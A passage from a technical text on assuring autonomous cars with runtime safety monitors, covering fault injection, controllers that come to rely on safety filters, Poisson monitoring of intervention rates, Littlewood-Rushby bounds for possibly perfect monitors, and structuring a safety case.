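Replay covers only the mistakes that the planner makes in the chosen scenarios. The team can test rarer ones by injecting faults. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies each fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it is expected to cause. For the example car, a fault might delete the vehicle ahead from the planner's object list for one second, starting when the gap falls below 30 m, with a rear-end collision as the expected hazard. The framework's experiments inject faults into high-level mission commands, close to the points where the vehicle must make a decision. Injecting faults there shows whether the monitor detects the problem while the vehicle can still recover.

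Some test faults should affect the planner and monitor together, such as a dirty shared camera or a clock that runs late. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports 47 tests with single faults and 33 with several at once, first in simulation and then on a real Renault Mégane. The supervisor identified the right event in 94% of the fault tests on average. That is respectable for a research car, but a supervisor with this average could still miss one type of fault nearly every time.

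A search program can look for dangerous scenarios that nobody thought of. *SafePlanner* (2026) generates them for Baidu's Apollo driving software by combining 80 kinds of scene change with 32 kinds of behaviour by other road users. In 20,635 test cases, it found 520 hazardous behaviours, which its developers sorted into 15 categories. The tests exercised only 63% of the planner's decision branches.

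That search targeted the planner. To find the cases that both components miss, the team has to test the planner and monitor as one system and search for scenarios that end in a crash with the monitor switched on. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes a method that would suit this, because it treats the controller as a black box and makes few assumptions about the system under test. The method adapts robot route-planning techniques to search for a sequence of conditions that leads to failure, and the paper reports a trial on a simulated car with a neural-network controller. The team shouldn't calculate coverage from the results of any such search, because it selects hazards by how dangerous they are, not by how often they occur on the road.

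Timing tests have to run on the car's own computer, since a simulator can pause the traffic while a slow check finishes. The team should use the most crowded scenes, run every other program at full load, and measure the time from when a hazard appears to when the brakes act. In the example car, the limit is half a second. If the longest measured time exceeds that, the team has to increase the minimum following distance. A larger planner can slow an unchanged monitor if the two share a processor or a memory bus.

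To test for false alarms, the team has to run the monitor fully active in ordinary traffic, with other drivers following behind so that needless braking can cause a collision. After each intervention, the team can rerun the scene from the same moment without the monitor. If the car carries on safely, the intervention was unnecessary that time, although the plan may still have broken the safety rule. The car has to drive about 30,000 km without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that false alarms happen less than once per 10,000 km.

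### Training with the monitor active

A team that trains its controller by trial and error, even in simulation, has to decide whether to run the monitor during training. If it does, the controller never experiences the crashes that the monitor prevents and may never learn to avoid them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls the monitor a filter, describes three options. The team can add the filter only after training, use it during training as well, or use it during training and also give the controller feedback about the filter's corrections. The textbook warns that a controller trained with the second option "may rely on the filter".

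Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this reliance. They trained controllers to steer a simulated robot across a flat area with randomly placed obstacles. Some trained behind a safety filter, some received a penalty for proposing unsafe commands, and some had both. The penalty grew with the size of the correction the filter would make. The experimenters then tested each controller in 1,000 new environments:

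| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the controller trained with only the filter did worse than one trained without any protection. This is clear evidence that the controller had come to rely on the filter, though the task was very simple. The penalty removed most of the problem. With 1,000 tests each, the difference between 91.9% and 92.7% is too small to show that the training filter made the final controller safer, although it did prevent crashes during training.

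The results also show that coverage can be misleading. If every failure counts as an accident, the filter prevented 98% of accidents for the controller that relied on it, but only 86% for the controller trained with the penalty. With the filter, both controllers failed about 1% of the time. An assessor who looked only at coverage would prefer the worse controller, which fails in 61% of runs without the filter.

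A penalty doesn't always work so well. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play a version of the game Snake with a "shield" that blocks risky moves. In 1,000 games without the shield, an agent that had never trained with one won 870. An agent trained behind the shield won 698, and two that also lost points for each blocked move won 776 and 741. With the shield on, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games. The researchers suggest that the danger was harder to learn because the shield penalised moves that only might lead to a crash later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a probability that declines during training, so that the agent gradually begins to experience the results of its bad choices.

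Other researchers consider a controller's reliance on its filter harmless, or even useful, if the filter will always be present. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to respect the safety constraints, provided the same filter stays on in service. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe command and never changes a safe one. *FAITH* (2026) also trains its controller through a filter and adds no safety term to the reward. This resembles the filter-only training that did so badly when Yang and colleagues tested it without the filter.

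Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental support for this view in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game in which a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Controllers that trained and played with the same filter won 76.5% of their simulated games. Adding the filter only for the matches made controllers trained without it safer in this game, but none of them won more than 53.5%, because they kept proposing unsafe moves and the filter interrupted them.

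In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, one group of controllers won 68% of its games without the filter and 46% with the filter added late, and the filter made it no safer. A team that adds a monitor to a finished planner could see a similar loss of performance.

However, the filter in these experiments was a neural network, and even the best controllers committed a safety violation in about one game in ten. Wu and colleagues don't report how their controllers played without the filter, so the results don't show how much the controllers relied on it. Such reliance may not matter in a game, but a car's safety case usually counts the planner and the monitor as two layers of protection, and a planner that relies on the monitor provides less protection of its own.

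The evidence favours training the planner with the monitor active, penalising it for each correction, and then testing it with the monitor both on and off. The penalty may have a drawback because it discourages only the mistakes the monitor can detect. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using alarms in training would reduce coverage further. Nobody seems to have answered that for driving, which gives a team that trains this way more reason to test the planner and monitor together again afterwards.

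### Intervention rates in service

Once the cars are on the road, accidents are too rare to give early warning of a problem. Interventions are more frequent, so a change in their rate can show up sooner. Suppose testing led the team to expect two interventions in 10,000 km. If interventions happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing k or more is

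P(k or more) = 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!)

| Interventions in 10,000 km | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 0.0045 |

Seven or more would be very unlikely if nothing had changed, so the team should investigate. But if the team checks 100 cars separately, there is a 36% chance that at least one will reach seven by luck. It is better to combine the counts from cars that run the same software and set the limit for the group.

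Interventions are also not fully independent. One badly marked construction site could trigger ten in a morning, and a single hazard can cause a rejection at several consecutive checks. The team should count each episode once and look at where the episodes happened. Difficult surroundings raise the rate too. In one benchmark in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), the number of interventions over 200 runs ranged from 622 to 1,354 depending on the obstacle setting. Interventions could increase similarly when a fleet expands into a busier district, even if no component is at fault.

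A fall in the rate is harder to interpret. If the true rate is still two interventions per 10,000 km, there is a 13.5% chance of seeing none over that distance, and the team would need about 23,000 km without one before the probability fell to 1%. Even then, the planner may have improved, the roads may have been easier, or the monitor may be missing hazards, for example because its lidar no longer detects dark vehicles.

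To tell these apart, the team can regularly feed the monitor recorded hazards while the car is parked, using data from the car's current sensors where possible. If the monitor used to reject 90 of 100 dangerous plans and now rejects 60, it has deteriorated. The team can also track how close the car comes to breaking the rule. A better planner should keep larger gaps. If the interventions stop but the measured gaps cluster just above 27.8 m, the planner has probably learned to stay just inside the monitor's limit, where a small measurement error could hide a real breach. Gaps measured by the monitor's own sensor can't reveal that the sensor is faulty, so this check needs a second source of measurements.

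### What to retest after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that a team needs to assess the whole pair again whenever the learned component changes. Other updates can matter just as much:

| Update | What may change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner | The mix of mistakes, and how often the monitor intervenes | New runs without the monitor, replay, search for joint failures, false-alarm runs |
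| Perception software that both components use | The objects that both miss, and measurement errors | Everything for a retrained planner, plus faults in the shared inputs and new error allowances |
| Monitor's rule, margins or alarm settings | Coverage and false alarms | The safety proof, replay of the current planner's crashes, false-alarm runs |
| Fallback, brakes or tyres | The recoverable states | Stopping tests, a recalculated rule, replay |
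| Computer or other software running on it | Delays | Timing tests at full load, injected computer faults |
| New roads, speeds or weather | Every rate measured so far | All the tests, in the new conditions |

The team should choose the row based on what the update can affect, not on the name of the module engineers edited. For example, a change to Waymo's prediction software led its cars to start moving beside stopped school buses.

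*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) adds the states that a monitor flags to the training data for both the neural controller and the neural barrier function used to show that the controller is safe. This can repair both, but an error in the new data can also make both wrong in the same way. The team should test both against hazards that it kept out of the retraining.

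Full retesting is possible in simulation but takes a lot of computing time. The 10 million km needed to collect 100 crashes would take one car about 185,000 hours at 15 m/s, or 1,000 simulators running in real time about eight days. A team that retrains its planner every week could not finish the test before the next update. It would have to simulate faster, release less often or accept a less precise estimate of coverage.

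Before release, the new planner can also run in the background on cars that the old one is driving, while the monitor checks the plans of both. This shows how often the monitor would reject the new plans on real roads, but not where the new planner would have taken the car, so the team still needs simulation and a small supervised trial. The team should then decide whether to release the planner based on accidents with the monitor running. By that standard, a team choosing between C2 and C5 would have kept C2, even though C5 drove better on its own.

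## Calculating how much safety the monitor adds

Suppose an assessor wants to show that the example car, with its monitor running, fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. The most direct evidence would be a long period of driving without a failure. If failures happen independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when λ is one in a million, which gives

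T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ ≈ 3 million hours

One car driving day and night would need 342 years, and a thousand cars would need about four months. A single failure would raise the total driving time required to about 4.7 million hours.

According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing critical software, the hours count only if the software stays exactly the same throughout, the conditions match the intended use, and somebody notices every failure. An assessor can't make up for slightly different conditions by claiming slightly less confidence, because software has many decision points where a small change in the input can produce completely different behaviour.

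The models of coincident failure showed that two components tend to fail in the same difficult scenes, so testing the planner and monitor separately and multiplying the results can overstate the pair's safety. Suppose the planner produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 hours, which takes only 3,000 hours of testing to show, and the monitor misses one hazard in 1,000 when tested separately. Multiplying these rates predicts that the pair will fail once in a million hours. But if the monitor misses one in 20 of the hazards that this planner actually causes, the pair will fail once in 20,000 hours. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* argues that pairing a main program with a checker brings the same difficulty as pairing two similar programs, in a somewhat subtler form.

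### The possibly perfect monitor

Littlewood and Rushby found two quantities that an assessor can multiply. Their idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to claim that it has no design faults. An assessor could then describe the backup by the probability that this claim is wrong, instead of by how often it fails.

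A monitor can be treated in the same way if it is simple enough. It is perfect if it never fails with respect to its stated rule, however long it runs. Let pB be the probability that it is imperfect, and let fA be the rate at which the controller breaks the rule. The derivation considers a short time t:

1. A missed hazard happens when the controller breaks the rule and the monitor does not detect it. The aim is to limit P(controller fails and monitor misses it).
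2. A monitor that misses a breach must be imperfect. The probability in step 1 is therefore at most P(controller fails and monitor is imperfect), which also includes the cases where an imperfect monitor happens to detect the breach.
3. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals P(controller fails, given that the monitor is imperfect) × P(monitor is imperfect).
4. Knowing that the monitor has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether the controller will fail at this moment. The first factor is therefore just P(controller fails), or fA × t.
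5. The chance of a missed hazard in time t is at most fA × t × pB. Dividing by t gives a rate of at most fA × pB.

Step 4 would not work with two failure rates, because if the monitor has missed a hazard, the scene is probably hard and the planner is more likely to fail too. Whether the monitor contains a fault, however, does not depend on the scene.

If 1,000 teams each built a monitor by the same methods and one team made a mistake, pB would be one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the faulty monitor misses every hazard and the other 999 miss none, so on average the monitors miss one hazard in 1,000. But a company puts a single design in its whole fleet. If that design is the faulty one and the planner breaks the rule once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day could have ten missed hazards a day. An assessor can use the result as the expected risk before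 learning whether the company's monitor is faulty, but not as a prediction of the rate the fleet will experience.

The assessor also has to estimate fA and pB, and the uncertainties in the two estimates may be correlated. Suppose the project was equally likely to have been careful, with both numbers at 0.0001, or careless, with both at 0.0019. Each number averages 0.001, and the product of these averages is one in a million, but the average of the two possible products is about 1.8 in a million.

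Littlewood and Rushby argue that the controller and monitor are so different that any such link should come from mechanisms they share, such as a sensor. They therefore count failures of those mechanisms separately:

rate of missed hazards ≤ M1 + FA × PB1

M1 is the rate of missed hazards caused by shared mechanisms. FA is the assessor's average estimate of the controller's failure rate, excluding the failures already in M1. PB1 is the assessor's probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss hazards. If the assessor suspects that the same careless team built both components, M1 should include an allowance for that.

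### How much shared failures matter

Suppose FA is 0.001 per hour, PB1 is 0.001 and M1 is 0.00001 per hour. The limit is then

0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000011 per hour

or one missed hazard in about 91,000 hours. Without the monitor, the car would fail about once in 990 hours. Shared failures make up 91% of the remaining rate, so improving anything else has little effect:

| Change | Missed hazards per million hours |
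|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Controller fails a tenth as often | 10.1 |
| Monitor a tenth as likely to be imperfect | 10.1 |
| Monitor ten times as likely to be imperfect | 20 |
| Shared failures a tenth as frequent | 2 |

The car in this example still misses the target of one failure in a million hours by a factor of 11. To meet it, the designer would have to bring M1 below 0.000001 per hour, and proving that by driving alone would again take about three million hours. The problem is now in the shared parts, where engineers can at least trace the wiring, separate the sensors and inject faults.

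Assessors may not accept a very low figure for M1. Littlewood and Rushby report that, for British civil nuclear systems, the lowest recommended claim for the probability of common-cause faults is 0.00001, however good the evidence. They think good design can make M1 small, since it covers only shared mechanisms. Their view is reasonable for two components with separate sensors, but much harder to defend if both depend on one camera.

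The formula also counts a hazard as caught once the monitor raises an alarm, even if the fallback then fails. If the fallback is unavailable 5% of the time because of hidden faults, as in the earlier example, the car would have another 0.00005 failures per hour, more than four times the total above. Testing the fallback before every shift would reduce the added failures to 0.0000005 per hour.

### The false-alarm term

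The controller plays no part in a false alarm, so its low failure rate does not help. A monitor that is perfect in this respect never raises one. The rate is therefore the rate for an imperfect monitor multiplied by the probability of having one, plus any false alarms caused by shared mechanisms:

rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2

PB2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms, and FB2 is how often it would raise them if it were. PB2 may differ from PB1, because a fault can cause false alarms without making the monitor miss anything.

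If a missed hazard costs c1 and a false alarm costs c2, the full formula is

risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2)

Suppose a missed hazard does one unit of harm. Suppose also that M2 is 0.05 per hour, FB2 is 50 per hour and PB2 is 0.001, so the car has 0.1 false alarms an hour. The monitor prevents about 0.001 units of harm an hour, so it does more harm than good if the average false alarm does more than about 0.01 units of harm. That would be true if more than one in 100 false alarms caused an accident as serious as a missed hazard.

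If the true figure is one in 1,000, false alarms add 0.0001 units of risk an hour. The total is 0.000111 units, about a ninth of the risk without the monitor. But false alarms now account for 90% of it, so the designer would reduce risk far more by halving them than by eliminating every missed hazard.

Improving the planner can make the monitor do more harm than good. Suppose retraining reduces FA to 0.00001 per hour and the false alarms stay the same. The monitor then prevents only 0.00001 units of harm an hour and still causes 0.0001. It therefore makes the retrained car several times more dangerous, even though it made the old one nine times safer.

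Littlewood and Rushby define the costs as worst-case consequences, but average consequences are better for deciding whether to fit a monitor. The worst result of a hard stop is a fatal rear-end collision, and if the designer counted every false alarm as a fatal collision, the monitor would look about 100 times more harmful than helpful. When false alarms really are that harmful, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that PB2 might have to be as low as one in a million. Testing can ease this requirement by showing that even an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms only rarely.

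### Perfect with respect to the rule

A perfect monitor enforces its rule without fail, even if the rule is a bad one. The A300's monitor, which treated a real roll rate as faulty data, would count as perfect. Littlewood and Rushby considered extending perfection to the rule but decided against it, because a rule matches the real danger better in some situations than in others. An assessor therefore has to measure how well the rule works across situations, as with any fallible component.

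Dangerous outputs that break none of the monitor's rules, such as steering into a cyclist when the rules cover only the vehicle ahead, can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose the planner produces dangerous outputs 0.001 times an hour, and one in ten breaks no rule. The monitor then misses 0.0001 hazards an hour from this cause alone, about nine times the limit of 0.000011.

The false-alarm term also leaves out some rejections. A conservative rule forbids some plans that would have been safe, and even a perfect monitor rejects them. The formula does not count these rejections because the monitor is applying its rule correctly. The assessor has to measure how often they happen in ordinary driving and add that rate to the 0.1 an hour.

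For a car, the monitor's perception causes the same difficulty. A short program that compares a gap with 27.8 m may well be perfect, but the lidar and software that measure the gap are not. Their misses depend on the scene, as the planner's failures do, so the assessor can't account for them with PB1. The estimate needs a separate term for scenes in which the planner fails and the monitor's perception misses the hazard.

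### Evidence for the probability

PB1 is a judgment about one particular monitor, so nobody can measure it by watching that monitor run. Littlewood and Rushby would base it on a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests that reveal no failures. They consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible but acknowledge that assessors have no experience setting such numbers.

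The remaining doubt comes from the ways a proof can be wrong or incomplete. The chapter on their approach lists several: the proof tool may be unsound, part of the specification may be wrong, or the verification may leave gaps between the design and the program that runs. An assessor can give each of these a probability and add them up. If the figures were 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.0003, for example, PB1 would be 0.001. Another assessor can then at least challenge each figure separately.

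A single test failure during the final assessment also undermines the claim, because it shows that the monitor is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby say that the developers must then replace the monitor entirely. They can't fix the fault and keep the same probability, because the process that was supposed to produce a perfect monitor has produced a faulty one.

*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of similar systems as evidence. This evidence is sensible to use but weak on its own. If a company had built 30 monitors by the same methods and all were perfect, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten monitors built that way are imperfect. To lower that bound to one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 perfect monitors. The operating record also can't confirm that a monitor is perfect, because one that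 has not failed yet may still contain a fault.

*Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, so a monitor's probability of perfection applies only to the environment it was estimated for. If the monitor's proof assumes dry roads, the company needs a new argument before using it on icy ones.

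### Quasi-perfect monitors

Long failure-free testing ought to raise confidence that a monitor is perfect, but it may barely do so. A monitor that fails once in a billion hazards would pass almost any test, so a clean record can't distinguish it from a perfect one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, avoid this problem by treating the two alike. They call a component quasi-perfect if its chance of failing on a demand, an occasion when it has to act, is no more than a tiny number ε. For two protection systems, either of which can make the plant safe,

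P(both fail on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

Here pA is the main system's chance of failing on a demand, and pB is now the probability that the backup is not quasi-perfect. The first term covers a quasi-perfect backup, which fails at most a fraction ε of the time. The second covers a worse backup, which is again assumed to prevent no failures. Setting ε to zero gives the original result.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions in an example where the main system fails at most once in 10,000 demands and ε is one in a million. The assessor is 95% confident that at least 22% of programs built like the backup are perfect, a figure taken loosely from Knight and Leveson's experiment, where six of the 27 programs never failed. The results are upper limits on failures per million demands, with at least 85% confidence:

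| Failure-free tests | Perfect version | Quasi-perfect version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| 100,000 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| 10 million | 76.0 | 1.0 |

Testing strengthens the quasi-perfect claim a great deal, but only after several million tests. If the assessor starts out confident that at least 90% of such programs are perfect, the original version gives the lower of the two limits after 100,000 tests, 2.8 compared with 3.5 for the quasi-perfect version. Since both limits are cautious, Zhao and colleagues advise calculating both and using the better one.

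The right ε depends on how often the monitor has to act. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years, so an ε of 0.0001 would give it a 99% chance of never failing. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year for ten years, would face about 30,000 demands if its planner broke the rule once in 1,000 hours. The same 99% chance would then require an ε of about one in three million. Testing would start to help only after the monitor had handled millions of realistic hazards without a miss, which is probably feasible only in simulation.

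### Bounds that allow for linked doubts

The assessor's estimates of the controller and the monitor may still be linked after shared failures have been separated out. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, give limits that hold whatever the link is. The simplest comes from multiplying the two claimed bounds and adding the doubts about them. If an assessor is 95% confident that the main system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that the backup's chance of being imperfect is below 0.01, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in ten million. The product of the true values can exceed this limit only if at least one claim is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 5%.

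By the same reasoning, an assessor who is 95% confident in each of the three numbers in the worked example of the car can be at least 85% confident that the rate of missed hazards is below 0.000011 per hour.

The average probability of failure is harder to limit, because the remaining doubt could include very high failure probabilities. With only the two 95% claims about the protection system, the worst possible average is about one failure in 20 demands. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that both claims are wrong together, in which case the main system could fail on every demand and the backup could be certain to be imperfect. If the assessor can also rule out a failure probability above 0.001 for the main system and a probability of imperfection above 0.1 for the backup, the limit falls to about five failures in a million demands. Firm upper limits therefore reduce the worst possible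 average much more than slightly tighter estimates do.

Littlewood and Povyakalo also give a limit of two in a million for an assessor who knows only that each average is below its 95% limit. An assessor should not use it, because someone could hold all those beliefs and still allow a four-in-a-million chance that the main system always fails and the backup is certainly imperfect. That chance alone makes the average at least four in a million. For nearly the same beliefs, the 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues gives about 300 in a million.

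All these methods need an assessor to commit to numbers. A reviewer of the 2017 paper doubted that assessors who might face legal consequences would be any more willing to guess a few percentages than a complete probability distribution. Zhao and colleagues accept that the task remains difficult, and they regard refusing to guess as the "safe and honest option" for an assessor who can't justify even a few percentages.

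### Monitors known to miss hazards

If testing has shown that a monitor misses hazards, PB1 is 1 and the limit becomes M1 + FA, the same as having no monitor. The formula would therefore give no credit to the monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested, even though it prevented more than half of the crashes. It would also give no credit to a monitor too complex for anyone to plausibly claim it is perfect, which probably includes any monitor built largely from learned components.

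The benefit of such a monitor has to be measured. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), the safety gain mentioned earlier ranges from −1 to 1. A negative score means the monitor made the system less safe, a result the formula for missed hazards can never give. But the measurement applies only to the controller tested, because retraining changes the mix of mistakes and therefore the monitor's coverage.

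A perfect monitor stops every hazard its rule covers, so the mix of those hazards does not matter, and PB1 stays the same when the planner changes. The other terms can still move in opposite directions. Suppose retraining halves FA to 0.0005 per hour but raises M1 from 0.00001 to 0.000015, because the new planner relies more on the shared camera. The planner alone now fails about half as often, yet the limit for the pair rises from 11 to 15.5 missed hazards per million hours. Hazards outside the rule can increase in the same way. A quasi-perfect monitor is more vulnerable to a change of planner, because ε is an average over the hazards it meets, and a new planner may produce more of the few it misses.

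In their earlier work on two fallible systems, Littlewood and Povyakalo offer another way to give a fallible component some credit. The assessor states a doubt d, the probability that the two systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the worst case, they then fail together every time the better one fails, so

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB × (1 − d) + pA × d

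where pA belongs to the better system. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and d is 10%, the limit is about one in 10,000. After the pair handles 2,000 demands without failing, this improves to about one in 48,000.

The starting doubt strongly affects how much testing the pair needs. Suppose one system fails once in 10,000 demands, the other once in 1,000, and the target for the pair is one failure in a million demands. With a doubt of 10%, the assessor needs 43,667 failure-free demands, but with a doubt of 1%, only 1,055. For a car, each demand would be a realistic hazard presented to the planner and monitor together.

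## Writing the safety case

In a safety case for the example car, the company has to connect a claim about collisions to its proofs, tests and records. Many engineers write such cases in a notation called Claims, Argument, Evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is factual material such as a test report, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

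*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the UK's defence research laboratory, adds two tools to this notation. A side claim explains why several smaller claims are enough to establish a larger one. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Some defeaters, such as a recorded collision, suggest that the claim is false. Others, such as the discovery that nobody had compared the simulator with a real car, only weaken the claim's support.

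Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend making each step of the argument deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This can require more evidence, as they acknowledge, but it makes reviewing easier because a reviewer can look for a situation in which all the smaller claims are true and the larger one is false. Suppose the only support for "the car hits nobody" is "the monitor enforces the following distance". The car could keep that distance and still hit a cyclist alongside, so the argument needs another claim.

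### The claims for the example car

Suppose the company wants to claim that the car causes a collision less than once in a million hours when it drives at up to 15 m/s on dry roads. Eight smaller claims support this:

1. The safety rule covers every collision the planner could cause, or the case names another control for the rest.
2. The monitor's program enforces the rule.
3. The monitor's inputs are accurate enough, and independent enough of the planner's.
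4. The monitor and fallback act in time.
5. The fallback works from every state in which an alarm can occur.
6. No command reaches the brakes, steering or motor without passing the check.
7. False alarms add an acceptable risk.
8. All of this stays true after updates.

None of these will always hold, so the company has to estimate how often each one fails. Together, the failures must cause fewer than one collision per million hours. The earlier illustrative figures allowed up to 11 missed hazards per million hours, so the company could not make the claim with those figures.

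### The rule and the program

To show that the rule is sufficient, the company needs a list that matches each hazard to the condition or other control that deals with it, a proof like the one for RSS, and measurements that support the numbers in the formula. No evidence can fully prove that the hazard list is complete, but the company can search for collisions that happen while the monitor detects no breach and add a hazard to the list for each one it finds. It should also estimate how many such collisions remain and count them against the target.

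The evidence for the program is a formal specification, a machine-checked proof and tests of the compiled code on the car's own computer. Littlewood and Rushby mention an alternative, runtime verification, in which a tool generates the monitor from its specification. Either way, the specification may be wrong, and the proof may assume exact arithmetic that the computer does not perform. In the running example, the following-distance formula gives 27.84 m, so a programmer who typed in the rounded figure of 27.8 m would allow 4 cm too little. Engineers can answer this objection by rounding every number in the safe direction and comparing the program's verdicts with an independent, more precise calculation, especially close to the limit.

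### Inputs and timing

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is mainly for drones. It requires the monitor and the fallback to use only "assured" data, meaning data with enough evidence behind it. A component called the input manager must check all other data first. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with a model of how the machine behaves. In the example car, it could check that a gap closing at 3 m/s shrinks by about 0.3 m between checks.

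These tests catch erratic data but miss consistent errors, such as those of a perception program that never recognises people in wheelchairs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by learned perception. A plausibility check can also discard true data, as the A300's roll-rate limit did.

The company can answer this objection fairly well for the vehicle ahead, because conventional software can find a large solid object in lidar data. For pedestrians, the company has to measure how often the monitor fails to detect those that the planner has missed.

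An example from Bloomfield and colleagues shows that combining sensors helps much less when their errors are not independent. Recall is the share of real objects that a sensor detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. If five independent sensors each score 0.9 on both, a majority vote raises both to 0.991. If all five miss the same 5% of objects and only their other misses are independent, each sensor still has a recall of 0.9, but the vote misses 5.1% of objects instead of 0.9%. To reduce dependence, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the monitor a different type of input data or a separate computer. Otherwise, the company can justify a certain level of dependence and allow for it in the estimate.

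ASTM requires the designer to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. Suppose the longest delays in the example car are 0.10 s for a sensor scan, 0.08 s for processing, 0.10 s until the next check, 0.02 s for the check itself and 0.15 s for the brakes to build up force. The total is 0.45 s, just inside the half second that the rule allows.

The longest time measured in a test may not be the longest possible. A separate timer can limit this delay by starting the fallback whenever the monitor takes more than 0.07 s to return a result. The total delay then stays at 0.5 s even if the monitor hangs. Engineers still have to show that the timer works when the main computer fails, and that the other four delays have firm limits.

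### The fallback and the path to the brakes

To show that the fallback works, the company needs to calculate which states the fallback can recover from and run stopping tests on the most slippery road the company allows. Some tests should start at difficult moments, such as halfway through a lane change. ASTM also requires the designer to prevent harmful jolts when control switches. In a car, the steering might jump from the planner's angle to the fallback's.

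Other drivers can put the car in a state from which the fallback cannot guarantee safety. For example, if another car merges into the middle of the 27.8 m gap, it leaves about 11 m in front of the example car. If the merging car holds its speed, the example car needs about 1.4 s, including its half-second response, to slow down enough for the gap to be sufficient again. Until then, hard braking by the merging driver could cause a collision.

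The claim that the fallback works from every alarm state is therefore false as written. The company should exclude these cut-ins from the claim and estimate their risk separately. If ten happen an hour and one in a million leads to a collision, the car will average one such collision every 100,000 hours, which is ten times the target rate for all causes. The company might argue that the merging driver would be at fault, so the car would not have "caused" the collision. The safety case should then state openly that it excludes these collisions, because people would still get hurt.

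To show that no command bypasses the check, engineers start by listing everything that can move the car. ASTM requires exactly one source of output at all times, and the switch that selects it may take instructions only from the monitor. Engineers can test this by sending commands directly from the planner's computer and confirming that the brakes and steering ignore them.

The weak point is commands that bypass the monitor, because remote operators, parking functions and maintenance tools may all have their own route to the controls. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre shows that a car's own safety response needs checking too. The best solution is to place the monitor's check immediately before the brakes, steering and motor, and make their controllers reject messages from anywhere else.

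A remote operator may still need to overrule a false alarm. An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that remote helpers should have defined powers, with a record of each action and a quick way to withdraw their authority. The company could limit the example car to 1.5 m/s after an operator overrules an alarm. At that speed, the car can stop in about 1 m, including the distance it travels during its response time.

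### False alarms and updates

ASTM recommends, but does not require, that the designer choose the alarm threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate. Suppose one in 1,000 of the example car's false alarms causes a collision, and the company allots half of its total target to false alarms. The car may then have only one false alarm per 2,000 hours. The earlier example had one every ten hours, which is 200 times that limit. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that the car meets the limit, the company needs about 6,000 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm.

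The company may also undercount the harm. If a car brakes unnecessarily and another driver hits it from behind, the police may blame that driver, and the company may leave the crash out of its figures. A reviewer should ask for records of every collision that followed an intervention, whoever was at fault.

Updates to the controller affect all the other claims in the safety case. ASTM presents easier upgrades of the unverified controller as a benefit of a monitor. The proof that the monitor enforces its rule still holds after the controller is retrained, but the measured coverage may not, as Terrosi and colleagues found.

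The company can label each piece of evidence with the software versions and conditions it applies to. If the company retrained the planner, the proof and the stopping tests would still be valid, but the estimates of coverage, shared misses and false alarms would not.

### The monitor templates

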